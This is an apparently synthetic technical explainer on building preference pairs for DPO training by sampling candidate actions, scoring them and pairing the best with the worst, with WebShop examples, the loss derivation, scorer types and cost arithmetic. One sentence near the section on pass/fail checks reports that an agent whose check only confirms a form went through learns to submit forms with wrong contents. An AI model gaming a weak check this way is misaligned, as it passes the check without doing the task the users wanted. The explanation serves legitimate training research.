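# Building preference pairs from sampled actions: picking the best and worst candidates and deciding how many to draw

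## What a preference pair is and how a model learns from it

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example is a preference pair, which holds a better and a worse output for the same situation, and training makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one. Human annotators can compare outputs, but a cheaper method has become common, in which the model generates several outputs, an automatic scorer rates them, and two are kept as the pair. Anyone using this method must decide how many outputs to draw and which two to keep. Both choices affect what the model can learn, and drawing more outputs makes the data more expensive.

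The practice is used for both chatbots, which answer a prompt in one go, and agents, which are language models that work through a task by issuing a command, reading the result and issuing the next.

### One pair at a search page

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that cope with rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent starts at a search page, where it can only type a query, then clicks through results, product pages and options until it buys something. The shop returns a score only at the purchase, from 0 to 1, for how well the product fits the instruction.

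Suppose the model runs five times from that search page and produces five queries. The queries and scores below are illustrative.

| Query | Score |
|---|---|
| waterproof black and blue sneakers soft sole | 0.875 |
| black and blue sneakers | 0.75 |
| sneakers under 90 dollars | 0.5 |
| rain shoes | 0.375 |
| puffy black jacket | 0.125 |

The *prefix* is everything that comes before the model's output. Here it is the instruction and the empty search page; ten clicks later it would also include the earlier actions and the pages they opened. The model's output, here a query, is an *action*. Each of the five queries is a *candidate*, the five together are the *pool*, and N, the number of candidates, is 5. A candidate's *score* is the number a scorer gives it. If the first and last rows become the pair, the sneaker query is the *chosen* action, the jacket query is the *rejected* one, and the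 *score gap* is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. The same terms apply to a chatbot, where the prompt is the prefix and the whole response is the action.

Both members of a pair share their prefix. That may look like mere tidiness, but the standard training formula depends on it.

### From comparisons to a loss

The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 account of pairwise contests that statisticians also apply to sports teams. It gives every action a a real-valued quality r(x, a), where x is the prefix, and turns two qualities into the probability that one action wins:

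P(a₁ beats a₂ | x) = exp(r(x, a₁)) / [exp(r(x, a₁)) + exp(r(x, a₂))] = σ(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two equally good actions each win half the time. An advantage of 1 gives a win rate of about 73%, and an advantage of 2 gives about 88%. The win rate depends only on the difference between the two qualities, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

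For some years developers used this model in two stages. They fitted a separate network, the reward model, to human comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs with high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate network. They began from the usual goal of the second stage: high average reward, minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model at the start of training. That goal has an exact solution, which assigns each action the probability

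π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) × exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, a) = β log[π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible output. But it depends on the prefix alone, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. With a shared prefix the two Z terms cancel.

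What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO. For one pair, with a⁺ for the chosen action and a⁻ for the rejected one:

h = β × { log[π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)] − log[π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)] }

loss = −log σ(h)

π(a|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to action a after prefix x. An action usually has many tokens (the word fragments a model emits one by one), and its log probability is the sum of those tokens' log probabilities, leaving out the prefix. The margin h measures how far the odds of the chosen action against the rejected one have moved since the start of training, and β sets its scale. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

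At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so h = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If the probability of the sneaker query then rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of the jacket query falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the ratio between them triples, from 2 to 6. With β = 0.1, h is now 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11, and the loss has dropped to 0.640.

### What moves the model, and what does not

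Training changes the parameters a little at a time, against the gradient of the loss. For one pair the step is proportional to

β × σ(−h) × [∇ log π(a⁺|x) − ∇ log π(a⁻|x)]

The first term in the bracket makes the chosen action more likely, and the second makes the rejected action less likely. The factor σ(−h) weights each pair. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that every pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of one half, and that the weight shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

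These formulas don't use the scores 0.875 and 0.125. If the rejected action had been the second-best query, at 0.75, the pair would have had the same loss function and the same initial weight. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) make this their main objection to DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, because it means a slightly worse response counts the same as a toxic one. They subtract an offset from the margin, so the loss becomes −log σ(h − Δ), where Δ grows with the score gap and Δ = 0 gives plain DPO. They report better results than DPO across their tasks, especially when there were few pairs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, train the model's margin to match a target gap taken from a reward model. DPO is the special case of their framework with an infinite target, which explains why its push on a pair weakens but never quite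 stops.

With plain DPO, the scores affect training only by determining which two candidates form the pair, which of the two is labeled chosen, and whether the pair goes into the data.

The update does depend on the text of the two actions. If they are identical, the bracket is zero, the margin stays at zero, and the model learns nothing from the pair, however long it trains. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) describes a DPO dataset of 3,000 examples from the Light-R1 project in which some pairs had the same response on both sides. After filters for repeated queries and for pairs with matching final answers, 1,659 examples remained. Short actions such as search queries seem especially likely to produce identical pairs, since five draws can easily include the same words twice. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge actions in graphical interfaces, draws five responses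 per input and removes duplicates before pairing.

Partial overlap has a milder version of the same effect. Cai and colleagues give a toy programming example in which the task is to return the largest number in a list. If the rejected answer returns the smallest number, the update strengthens "take the maximum". If the rejected answer takes the maximum but wrongly never returns a number below zero, the shared part cancels and the update corrects only the zero bound. The model learns from the difference between the two answers, and the size of that difference need not match the score gap. A one-word change to a query can ruin a search, while two very different queries can do equally well.

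Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, extend the point from single pairs to whole datasets. Assuming independent draws of chosen and rejected responses, they show that the model with the lowest DPO loss is

π(a|x) ∝ [p⁺(a|x)/p⁻(a|x)]^(1/β) × π_ref(a|x)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the frequencies with which an action turns up as chosen and as rejected. If the two distributions coincide, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the best that training can do is reproduce the reference model.

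The loss also constrains only how likely the two actions are relative to each other, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Cai and colleagues measured this on a fixed set of 512 prompts. In a run that used the student model's own wrong answers as rejected responses, the log probability of the chosen responses fell by 6.8 on average, while that of the rejected ones fell by 16.3. This may be a problem for agents because many steps have few right actions and many wrong ones, so probability taken from one wrong action can move to another. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) give this reason in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* for adding to their loss an ordinary imitation term that directly raises the probability of the successful sequence.

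### Four kinds of scorer

The scores used to rank whole responses usually come from a reward model, a network that takes a prefix and an action and outputs one number. Developers typically take a fine-tuned language model, add a final layer that produces the number, and fit the resulting model to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.

A judge model is a language model that grades outputs against written instructions. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which people supplied only a text rubric and a language model did the labelling, for qualities such as safety. A judge doesn't need to be trained on comparisons, so it is convenient when someone can write down the criteria.

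Reward models and judges both rate an action by reading it, which can be a poor guide in the middle of a task because the value of a click depends on where it leads. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, show a WebShop case in which an agent at its second step should have put "women", "anti-slip" and the price ahead of the colour black, a priority the agent had trouble estimating. They address this with a value model, a network that learns to predict how well the task will end if the agent takes a given action. They first ran a tree search, which tries many continuations from shared points and averages the outcomes back to each action. They then built pairs from those averages and used DPO to train a small model of 1.3 billion parameters on them. A new action's score is the scaled log ratio of the trained model to the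 reference, as in the margin h. When this model was used to pick among sampled actions, an agent built on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, improved by 103% on WebShop.

The remaining option is to try the action and see. A *rollout* is one sampled completion of the task from a given point to its end. Running several rollouts after an action and averaging their final results gives the *process reward*, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RRO*, write in this form:

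r = (1/m) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ)

where m is the number of rollouts and each R is one final result.

For the top query in the table, "waterproof black and blue sneakers soft sole", m = 4, so the agent finishes the task four separate times after making the query. WebShop's final result is the share of requirements that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor for the type of product. The sneaker instruction has four requirements: waterproof, soft sole, the right colour and the right price. In the first and third rollouts, the agent buys a pair that meets all four, for a result of 1. In the second it buys a pair with hard soles, and in the fourth it doesn't select the colour, for a result of 0.75 each. The process reward is the average, (1 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.875.

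The jacket query's score is also the average of four rollouts. Three end with a jacket and score 0 if we take the type factor to be zero. In the fourth, the agent goes back to the search page and buys sneakers that meet two requirements, which scores 0.5. The average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.5)/4 = 0.125. A bad action can therefore score above zero, because the agent sometimes recovers from it.

A process reward therefore depends on both the action and the agent that continues after it. A more capable agent would recover from the jacket query more often. Xiong and colleagues use the same fine-tuned agent for every continuation and run five continuations per action. Averaging so few rollouts gives only a rough estimate. They don't need an average for the last action of a task, since the final result is already known.

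### Why the candidates come from the model in training

The outputs in a pair can also come from another model or from people. The argument for sampling them from the model being trained, called on-policy sampling, is that training then adjusts the probabilities of actions the model actually takes, rather than wasting effort on mistakes it would never make. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared methods on toy problems and full-scale language models and found that on-policy sampling helps most when the starting model rarely produces the best responses. As training moves the model towards those responses, fresh samples reflect the change. When good responses are already common at the start, training on a fixed dataset can work well enough.

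Sampling both actions in a pair from the model limits what it can learn. Pan and colleagues prove, in an idealized setting, that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response never appears in the comparisons. Real networks share parameters between outputs, so training will still have some effect on absent responses, but an agent whose five queries are all poor gets no example of a good one. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by taking the better action from GPT-4 demonstrations and only the worse one from the agent.

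There is also recent evidence against using a model's own failures as rejected responses. Cai and colleagues trained students of 7 to 72 billion parameters on pairs whose chosen response came from a stronger teacher. In all 18 configurations they tried on code generation, rejected answers from smaller, frozen models produced better students than the student's own wrong answers. This weakens the intuition that a model's own mistakes are always the most instructive, but the result does not carry over directly to pairs drawn from a single pool, because in their distillation setting the chosen response never comes from the student.

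Drawing several outputs and keeping the best is older than DPO. Best-of-N sampling, a common way to improve answers without training, generates N outputs, scores them and returns the top one. Methods such as RAFT and ReST, both from 2023, fine-tune the model on its own highest-scoring samples. Because they discard the other samples, nothing in them makes bad responses less likely, as Tajwar and colleagues point out. In their comparisons, methods that did discourage bad responses generally did better than pure imitation. DPO does this too, but it needs a rejected output to train against. The lowest-scored sample was an obvious choice, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes pairing it with the highest-scored one as conventional practice.

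## Making a pair from the best and worst candidates

Best-versus-worst selection turns a pool of candidates into a training pair in eight steps:

1. Fix the prefix.
2. Sample N candidates from the model.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Score the remaining candidates.
5. Label the highest-scored candidate as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected.
6. If their scores are equal, discard the pool.
7. Store the prefix together with the two actions.
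8. If the task continues, pick one action to execute and start again at the next prefix.

### One click in the sneaker task

In the next step of the shopping task, the agent has searched for "waterproof black and blue sneakers soft sole" and sees a page of results. The prefix is the instruction, the query and that page. Six draws give six clicks, but two open the same trail sneaker, so removing the repeat leaves five. The agent then finishes the task four times from each of the five. The outcomes are illustrative.

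| Action | Four final results | Score |
|---|---|---|
| open the waterproof trail sneaker | 1, 1, 1, 0.75 | 0.9375 |
| go to the next page of results | 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| go back to the search page | 0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625 |
| open the canvas sneaker | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| open the rain boots | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The click on the trail sneaker is the chosen action and the click on the rain boots is the rejected one. Their scores differ by 0.6875. The training record contains the prefix and these two clicks. It omits the three actions ranked between them, although they used 12 of the 20 rollouts. The agent then opens the trail sneaker, and the procedure repeats on the product page.

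### Where the rule comes from

The rule goes back at least to 2023, when Xu, Lee and colleagues used it in an iterative form of DPO with a fixed reward model. Two papers from January 2024 adapted it in different ways.

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, used best-and-worst pairs to train reward models rather than language models. Because human comparisons are expensive, they trained one preference model on half of their human data and used it to label pairs for a second. For each prompt in the other half, they sampled 64 responses from a language model at a temperature of 0.7 and used the first preference model to select the best and the worst. They then trained the second model on equal parts human and synthetic pairs.

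Their first model could only compare two responses at a time, so they found the best and worst with an elimination tournament. They split the 64 responses into 32 random pairs and compared each pair. They then paired up the winners, keeping the better response each time, until one was left, and did the same with the losers, keeping the worse response. That takes 32 + 31 + 31 = 94 comparisons, while comparing every response with every other would take 2,016.

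On summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model trained on the human half alone agreed with held-out human judgements 70.9% of the time. Adding the synthetic pairs raised this to 72.5%. Pace and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 summaries, and a separate rater compared that pick with an ordinary sample. The rater preferred the pick 85.2% of the time with human data alone and 90.4% with the synthetic pairs added. Across their datasets, the synthetic pairs helped about as much as the same number of extra human comparisons, or more.

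The improvement came from labels that were more often right. The first model was correct on only 72.5% of held-out Reddit comparisons. With two responses per prompt, it labeled every pair, including close calls, and the second model came out slightly worse than with no synthetic data (70.2%). With 64 responses per prompt, it labeled only the pair for which its prediction was most confident.

Pace and colleagues back this up with a theorem. Suppose the first model's estimate of how likely one response is to beat another is never off by more than ε. Write P for its estimate and P* for the true probability. Then, in an unlimited pool,

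P*(best beats worst) ≥ P(best beats worst) − ε ≥ P(a beats b) − ε ≥ P*(a beats b) − 2ε

for any other two responses a and b. The middle step holds because the selected pair is the one with the highest estimate. If the true preference is certain for some pair, the label on the selected pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% when ε is 0.1. The weak point is the assumption that the same bound covers every pair, including the strange responses that reach the extremes of a huge pool. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that a large N could exploit flaws in the first model, though they saw no sign of it at 64.

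Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to DPO in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using one model to both write and grade responses. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses and graded each out of five on criteria such as relevance and clarity. Because the grades varied, the model graded each response three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They paired the highest- and lowest-scored responses, or skipped the prompt if those scores were equal. After DPO on these pairs, the improved model repeated the process.

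On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges responses against those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% before DPO to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The gain was smaller in the third round, which brought the win rate to 22.97%. The method did little for mathematics and logic. These results are for the whole loop, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from how the pairs were picked.

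Later in 2024, Zhai and colleagues built pairs for single steps of an agent's task. Their tree search ran for up to 30 rounds and sampled five actions at each point it expanded. They then took the finished attempt with the highest reward. At each of its steps, they used the action taken as the chosen one and the candidate with the lowest estimated value as the rejected one. This doesn't exactly follow the best-versus-worst rule, because the chosen action may not have the highest estimated value at its step.

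They used pairs because a search of limited length can't precisely determine the value of each action. It's easier to tell a good action from a bad one when there are several to compare. For comparison, they trained a second value model on pairs of whole attempts. When each model picked among five actions at every step on WebShop, the agent's average reward was 0.61 with the step-level model and 0.50 with the whole-attempt model. On a question-answering task, fewer than 400 step-level pairs were enough for a significant improvement.

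### Temperature and duplicates

Temperature controls how varied the candidates are. If a model gives token i the probability pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T it gives

pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens. Suppose one token decides between two clicks, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.7, these become about 0.88 and 0.12, and the chance that five draws all produce the same click rises from 33% to 52%. A long response contains hundreds of such choices, so two samples will almost always differ somewhere, but a click may contain only one. This may be why Yuan and colleagues, like Pace and colleagues, could use 0.7 for whole responses, while Zhai and colleagues used 1 for actions. The drawback of a high temperature is that it produces more actions that the model would seldom take in normal use.

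*See2Refine* (2026) trains a model to design signals such as light-bar patterns and arm movements. To get variety, it instead samples with diverse beam search, an algorithm that builds several outputs in parallel and penalizes them for resembling each other.

Removing duplicates before scoring saves money, since each copy would need its own rollouts or judgements. It also prevents pairs made of two identical actions. Rollout scores depend partly on luck, so two copies of the same click can get different scores and could even end up as the best and worst candidates. The model would learn nothing from such a pair, even if the gap between the scores were large.

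*Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), a psychology project, filters out near-duplicates among whole responses using a cutoff of 0.95 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much text two passages share in the same order. Text overlap works less well for agents, because equivalent tool calls can list their arguments in different orders, and a one-digit difference can determine whether the task succeeds. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, instead treat two actions as equal if both call the same tool with the same arguments once the formatting is standardized. They argue that without this check, training could favour a way of writing the action over the decision itself.

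Chen and Yuille also remove actions that they can't parse, and *See2Refine* discards outputs in an invalid format. If such outputs stayed in the pool, they would tend to score lowest, so the rejected actions would mostly be formatting errors and the model would learn little about which valid action to take.

### Ties, and how many pairs to take from a pool

Ties are common when the scorer uses a coarse scale. *IPO* (2025) reports that a model grading responses from 1 to 5 often gave the better and the worse response the same number. Yuan and colleagues averaged three grades, which reduces ties by allowing scores in steps of a third. They still got 3,964 pairs from about 5,000 prompts in the first round, and only 6,942 from about 15,000 in the second. Ties probably explain part of the shortfall.

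Several candidates can also tie for the top or bottom score, even when the gap between the two scores is clear. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* breaks these ties at random. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes taking one chosen response from those tied at the top and up to two rejected responses from those tied at the bottom, so one pool can give two pairs.

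Some projects deliberately take more than one pair from each pool of candidates. Five candidates with different scores contain 5 × 4/2 = 10 possible pairs, and once the candidates are scored, forming the extra pairs takes almost no extra work. *See2Refine* starts with the best and worst, then adds other pairs from the same pool that clear its minimum score gap, keeping the 30% with the largest gaps. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares every possible pair. It makes 3,600 comparisons, six for each combination of question and retrieved text, and has 1,220 pairs left after dropping ties.

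Using all ten pairs changes what the model learns. All pairs start with the same weight, so the initial push on an action is proportional to the number of pairs in which it is chosen minus the number in which it is rejected. For five ranked actions, this difference is +4, +2, 0, −2 and −4 with all ten pairs, and +1, 0, 0, 0 and −1 with only the best-versus-worst pair. In the sneaker example, using all ten pairs would also make "go to the next page" more likely, which is reasonable if that ranking is right. But the scores of 0.75 for that click and 0.625 for going back to search are each based on four rollouts, so their order could easily be due to chance.

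### Where in a trajectory to build pairs

Besides the DPO formula, there is a more practical reason to keep both of an agent's actions in a pair on the same prefix. Suppose the click on the trail sneaker were paired with a click from another attempt, in which a poor query had returned only jackets. The second click would score low because of the query, and training would then discourage what may have been the best click available on that page.

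Pairs of whole attempts do share a prefix, the instruction, but DPO can't separate the good steps from the bad within each attempt, because it raises the probability of everything in the chosen attempt relative to everything in the rejected one. A successful attempt can contain a wasted search, and a failed one can contain nine good steps. Zhai and colleagues' comparison of 0.61 with 0.50 suggests that this limitation matters.

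Projects get the prefixes for step-level pairs from different places. Wang and colleagues let the model being trained produce the earlier steps. Zhai and colleagues use the steps of the best attempt in the tree. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, run several attempts per question, keep only those that end in the right answer, and then sample several candidate actions at each step of these attempts. Prefixes from successful attempts put the pairs on paths that lead to a right answer, but they probably contain few situations in which the agent has made a mistake and has to recover.

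Chen and Yuille take their prefixes from expert demonstrations. At each step, they use the expert's action as the chosen one and draw four candidates for the rejected side from the model being trained. Among the candidates that differ from the expert's decision, they reject the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. If all four match, they skip the step. The method takes little compute because nothing has to be executed or scored, but someone has to supply the demonstrations. On a benchmark of retail customer-service tasks, it raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model from 21.7% to 41.4%, compared with 40.0% for a reinforcement learning method that needs full attempts.

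If the agent generates its own path, the choice of which action to execute also shapes the later pairs. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study the effect of always executing the best candidate. They didn't train on the results, but their setup matches the last step of the procedure. One model proposes four or eight actions per turn, a second model picks one, and only that one runs. On long tasks in a computer terminal, accuracy improved by 5–10%, and the agents spent less time repeating failed commands. Pairs built along such a path would therefore describe better situations than the agent would usually reach by itself. Executing an ordinary sample instead would keep the prefixes realistic, but many candidates would be scored in attempts that can no longer succeed.

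The choice of scorer matters here too, because scoring a click with rollouts means making the click, carrying on from there, and then returning the environment to its earlier state for the next candidate. A simulated shop can do that, but Bhandari and colleagues point out that restoring earlier states is often impractical for agents in interactive settings. A judge model avoids the problem because it can rate all the candidates before any of them runs.

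### Judges and pass/fail checks

Rollout scores can also be misleading. Xiong, Jin and colleagues work with agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia or medical texts. Such an agent may already know the answer, so a useless search can still be followed by a correct answer and get a high score. They had GPT-4o rank the candidates instead. It ranked precise queries higher and repeated ones lower, and it ranked answering above searching once the agent had enough information.

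To compare the two signals, they trained critics, models that pick the agent's next action. On one set of multi-step questions, the critic trained on rollout scores had an F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 49.6, while the critic trained on GPT-4o's rankings had 57.9. A critic trained only on whether the final answer was right had 55.6, so in this setting rollouts were worse than no step-level signal. The result may not apply to shopping tasks, where the agent can't find the right product from memory.

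*Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the judge model use outside tools, such as web search for text and object detection for images. The model being trained produces five different responses, the judge ranks them, and the top and bottom responses form a pair. Another model then grades the pair as a whole. If the grade is too low, the system rewrites the prompts for both the responding model and the judge and tries again. The resulting dataset has 58,000 pairs and covers text, photographs, medical images and robot control. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.55% on five text datasets and 3.66% on nine datasets of images and text. These gains come from the tools, the retries and the pairing rule together.

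The simplest scorer is a program that returns pass or fail. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) uses one for a browser agent that clicks, types and fills in forms. The program, called a guardrail, checks each step, and a pair consists of an action that passed and one that failed on the same page. Verma first trains the agent to imitate recorded demonstrations, then applies DPO, and the project moves on only if the trained agent passes the guardrail more often than before.

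When actions are scored only as pass or fail, the best-versus-worst pair is any pass with any fail, and a pool without both gives no pair. If the agent passes 90% of the time at some step, 59% of pools of five contain no failure. Pass/fail checks therefore yield the most pairs at steps where the agent is unreliable, which is convenient, but they don't distinguish a good action from one that barely passes. The check must also test the right thing. Verma warns that if a program only checks whether the form went through, the agent learns to submit forms with the wrong contents.

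*Skill or Skip?* (2026) controls which options enter the pool. It studies agents that must learn when to use stored skills. At a given point, it forces one copy of the agent to use a skill and another to continue without it, then ranks the two by outcome and efficiency. This guarantees that both options appear, but it only works when the designer knows in advance which options to compare.

### Why people use the rule, and why one paper calls it naive

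The procedure needs no human labels once a scorer exists. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) had no money for human comparisons, so it scored four candidates per prompt and paired the highest eligible one with the lowest of the rest, which gave 12,204 pairs for its 8-billion-parameter model. A candidate whose reasoning was not in Cantonese could not be the chosen one. Scoring takes extra work, but it can prevent the labelling errors that arise from prompting for a good and a bad response and labelling them accordingly. When *CantoneseLLM v2* compared responses to a plain prompt with responses to one that encouraged verbosity, the plain ones won 54.2% of the time, the verbose ones won 19.9%, and the rest tied, so labels based on the prompt would have been backwards for about a fifth of the pairs.

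Pairing the best and worst candidates also gives the widest score gap in the pool, and a wide gap is less likely to disappear through bad luck in the scoring. In the sneaker example, the trail sneaker leads the next-page click by 0.1875. If one of its four rollouts had scored 0.25 instead of 1, the two would have tied. Its lead over the rain boots is 0.6875, which would disappear only if nearly three of those rollouts had scored 0 instead of 1.

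Finally, the selection step has no parameter except N. Pairing the best candidate with, say, the second-worst would require a reason, and probably an experiment to support it. We still have to choose a scorer and a temperature, but we would for any other way of selecting from a pool.

The rule only compares candidates with each other, so the best of five bad queries still becomes the chosen action. LLM-jp-4's developers guard against this by also requiring the top response to score above 6 for helpfulness.

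Wang and colleagues object for a different reason. They call taking the candidates with the highest and lowest process rewards straightforward but "naive", because it gives no guidance on when to stop sampling. A larger pool is more likely to contain a strong chosen action, but every additional candidate needs its own rollouts, and a fixed N draws the same number of candidates at every step. With N = 5, for example, it may draw four unnecessary candidates when the first was already good, or stop too early when all five were poor.

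They object to how much sampling the naive rule requires, but the rule did well in their own tests. They trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on pairs from pools of five candidates. Its average reward on WebShop rose from 48.94 after imitation training to 61.20, on a scale of 0 to 100. On a set of database tasks, it rose from 45.33 to 54.68. Their own method, which stops sampling as soon as a candidate scores at least as high as the previous action, reached 62.91 and 55.08 with fewer than two candidates per step on average.

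## What each extra candidate buys and costs

A larger pool is more likely to contain a good action, and it tends to have a wider gap between its highest and lowest scores. Each further candidate adds less to both benefits but takes the same amount of work.

### The chance of drawing a good action

Suppose the model produces a good action at some prefix with probability p. A single draw misses with probability 1 − p. The draws don't influence each other, so all N of them miss with probability (1 − p)^N, and

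P(at least one good candidate) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If one search query in five is good, the chance of drawing at least one good query is 20% with one draw, 36% with two, 67% with five, 89% with ten and 97% with sixteen. The Nth candidate matters only if none of the first N − 1 was good, so it adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to this chance, where p is the probability that a single draw is good. With p = 0.2, the second draw adds 16 percentage points, the fifth adds 8 and the tenth adds fewer than 3.

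Sampling a rare action takes a much larger pool. A 95% chance of drawing an action at least once requires 14 draws when its probability p on each draw is 0.2, 59 when p is 0.05, and 299 when p is 0.01.

A pair also needs an action to reject. If each sampled action is good with probability p and bad otherwise, the chance that N samples include both kinds is 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N. Steps where the agent is nearly always right therefore give few pairs, as with pass/fail checks.

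The formula applies to one prefix at a time, and using an average p makes the result too optimistic. Suppose p is 0.4 at half of the prefixes and 0 at the other half. The average is still 0.2, but five draws now find a good action in 46% of pools instead of 67%, and no value of N raises this above 50%. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) addresses a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where the model learns nothing from a prompt if all its rollouts end the same way. Its method uses part of the budget for a pilot that estimates how much the results vary for each prompt, then uses those estimates to choose which prompts get the rest.

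### How the gap widens

Most scorers give graded scores, so it is also worth asking how far apart the best and worst candidates will be. The usual starting point is to assume that scores at a prefix follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure them in standard deviations from their mean, and let φ(x) be the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) the share of scores below x. A given candidate has score x and beats all the others with density φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1), and any of the N candidates could be the one that does so. The average top score is therefore N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx. Because the curve is symmetric, the bottom score is on average equally far below the mean, which doubles the distance:

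expected gap = 2N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Quality-control engineers have long used this number to estimate the spread of a product's measurements from small samples. The values below up to N = 32 come from Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, and the last uses an approximation from *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026).

| N | Expected gap (standard deviations) | Added per extra candidate since the row above |
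|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 0.08 |
| 32 | 4.14 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 0.01 |

Going from 2 candidates to 5 widens the gap by 1.2 standard deviations with three more draws, while going from 32 to 200 takes 168 more draws to widen it by about 1.4. According to SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*, the gap would average 6.48 standard deviations with 1,000 candidates. That is less than three times the gap for five.

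The third candidate is an exception to the diminishing returns, because the average gap per candidate is the same with three candidates as with two. For any three numbers, the three distances between them add up to twice the largest distance, so the average gap with three candidates is exactly 1.5 times the average gap with two, whatever the distribution of the scores. Skufca and ben-Avraham (2018), in *Sampling with Costs*, prove the matching result for the single best of three samples from a symmetric distribution. They conclude that anyone who finds two samples worth drawing should draw at least three. The same advice applies to pairs if the value of a pair is proportional to its gap and each candidate takes the same resources.

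Larger pools also make the gap more predictable. Minitab lists the gap's standard deviation as 0.85 at N = 2, where the average gap is 1.13, and as 0.75 at N = 16, where the average is 3.53. About one in seven two-candidate pools has a gap smaller than a quarter of the scores' standard deviation, which is close to a tie. This practically never happens in a pool of sixteen.

In the sneaker example, the scores of the five clicks have a standard deviation of 0.26. The table predicts a gap of 2.33 × 0.26, or about 0.60, and the actual gap was 0.69. But WebShop scores can't fall outside 0 to 1, so the normal curve predicts the gap poorly for large pools. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gap would be (N − 1)/(N + 1). That is 0.67 with five candidates, 0.82 with ten and 0.94 with 32, so drawing more than about ten would add very little.

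### What a candidate costs in a long task

When rollouts supply the scores, the cost at one prefix is

N generated candidates + N × m rollouts

A rollout runs to the end of the task, so its length depends on where it starts. In a ten-step task with N = 5 and m = 4 at every step, a candidate for the first step takes 1 + 4 × 9 = 37 actions to sample and evaluate, because each of its four rollouts has nine actions left. A candidate for the ninth step takes 5 actions, and one for the tenth takes 1, because the task is then over and the result is known.

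Over the whole task, the model generates 5 × 10 = 50 candidates, and the rollouts add 5 × 4 × (9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0) = 900 more actions. The total is 950 actions, compared with 10 for one plain run. With one pair per step, this yields at most ten pairs.

For a task of T steps, the total is N × T + N × m × T(T − 1)/2. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a 20-step task needs 3,900 actions, about four times as many as a 10-step task.

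Adding one candidate at every step of the ten-step task takes another 190 actions, whether it is the sixth or the sixteenth. If scores are normally distributed, the sixth widens the average gap between the best and worst candidates by 0.21 standard deviations, and the sixteenth widens it by 0.06. The first five steps use 700 of the 900 rollout actions, so a developer could avoid most of them by building pairs only in the second half of the task. That would be a poor choice in a shopping task where the first query determines which products the agent ever sees.

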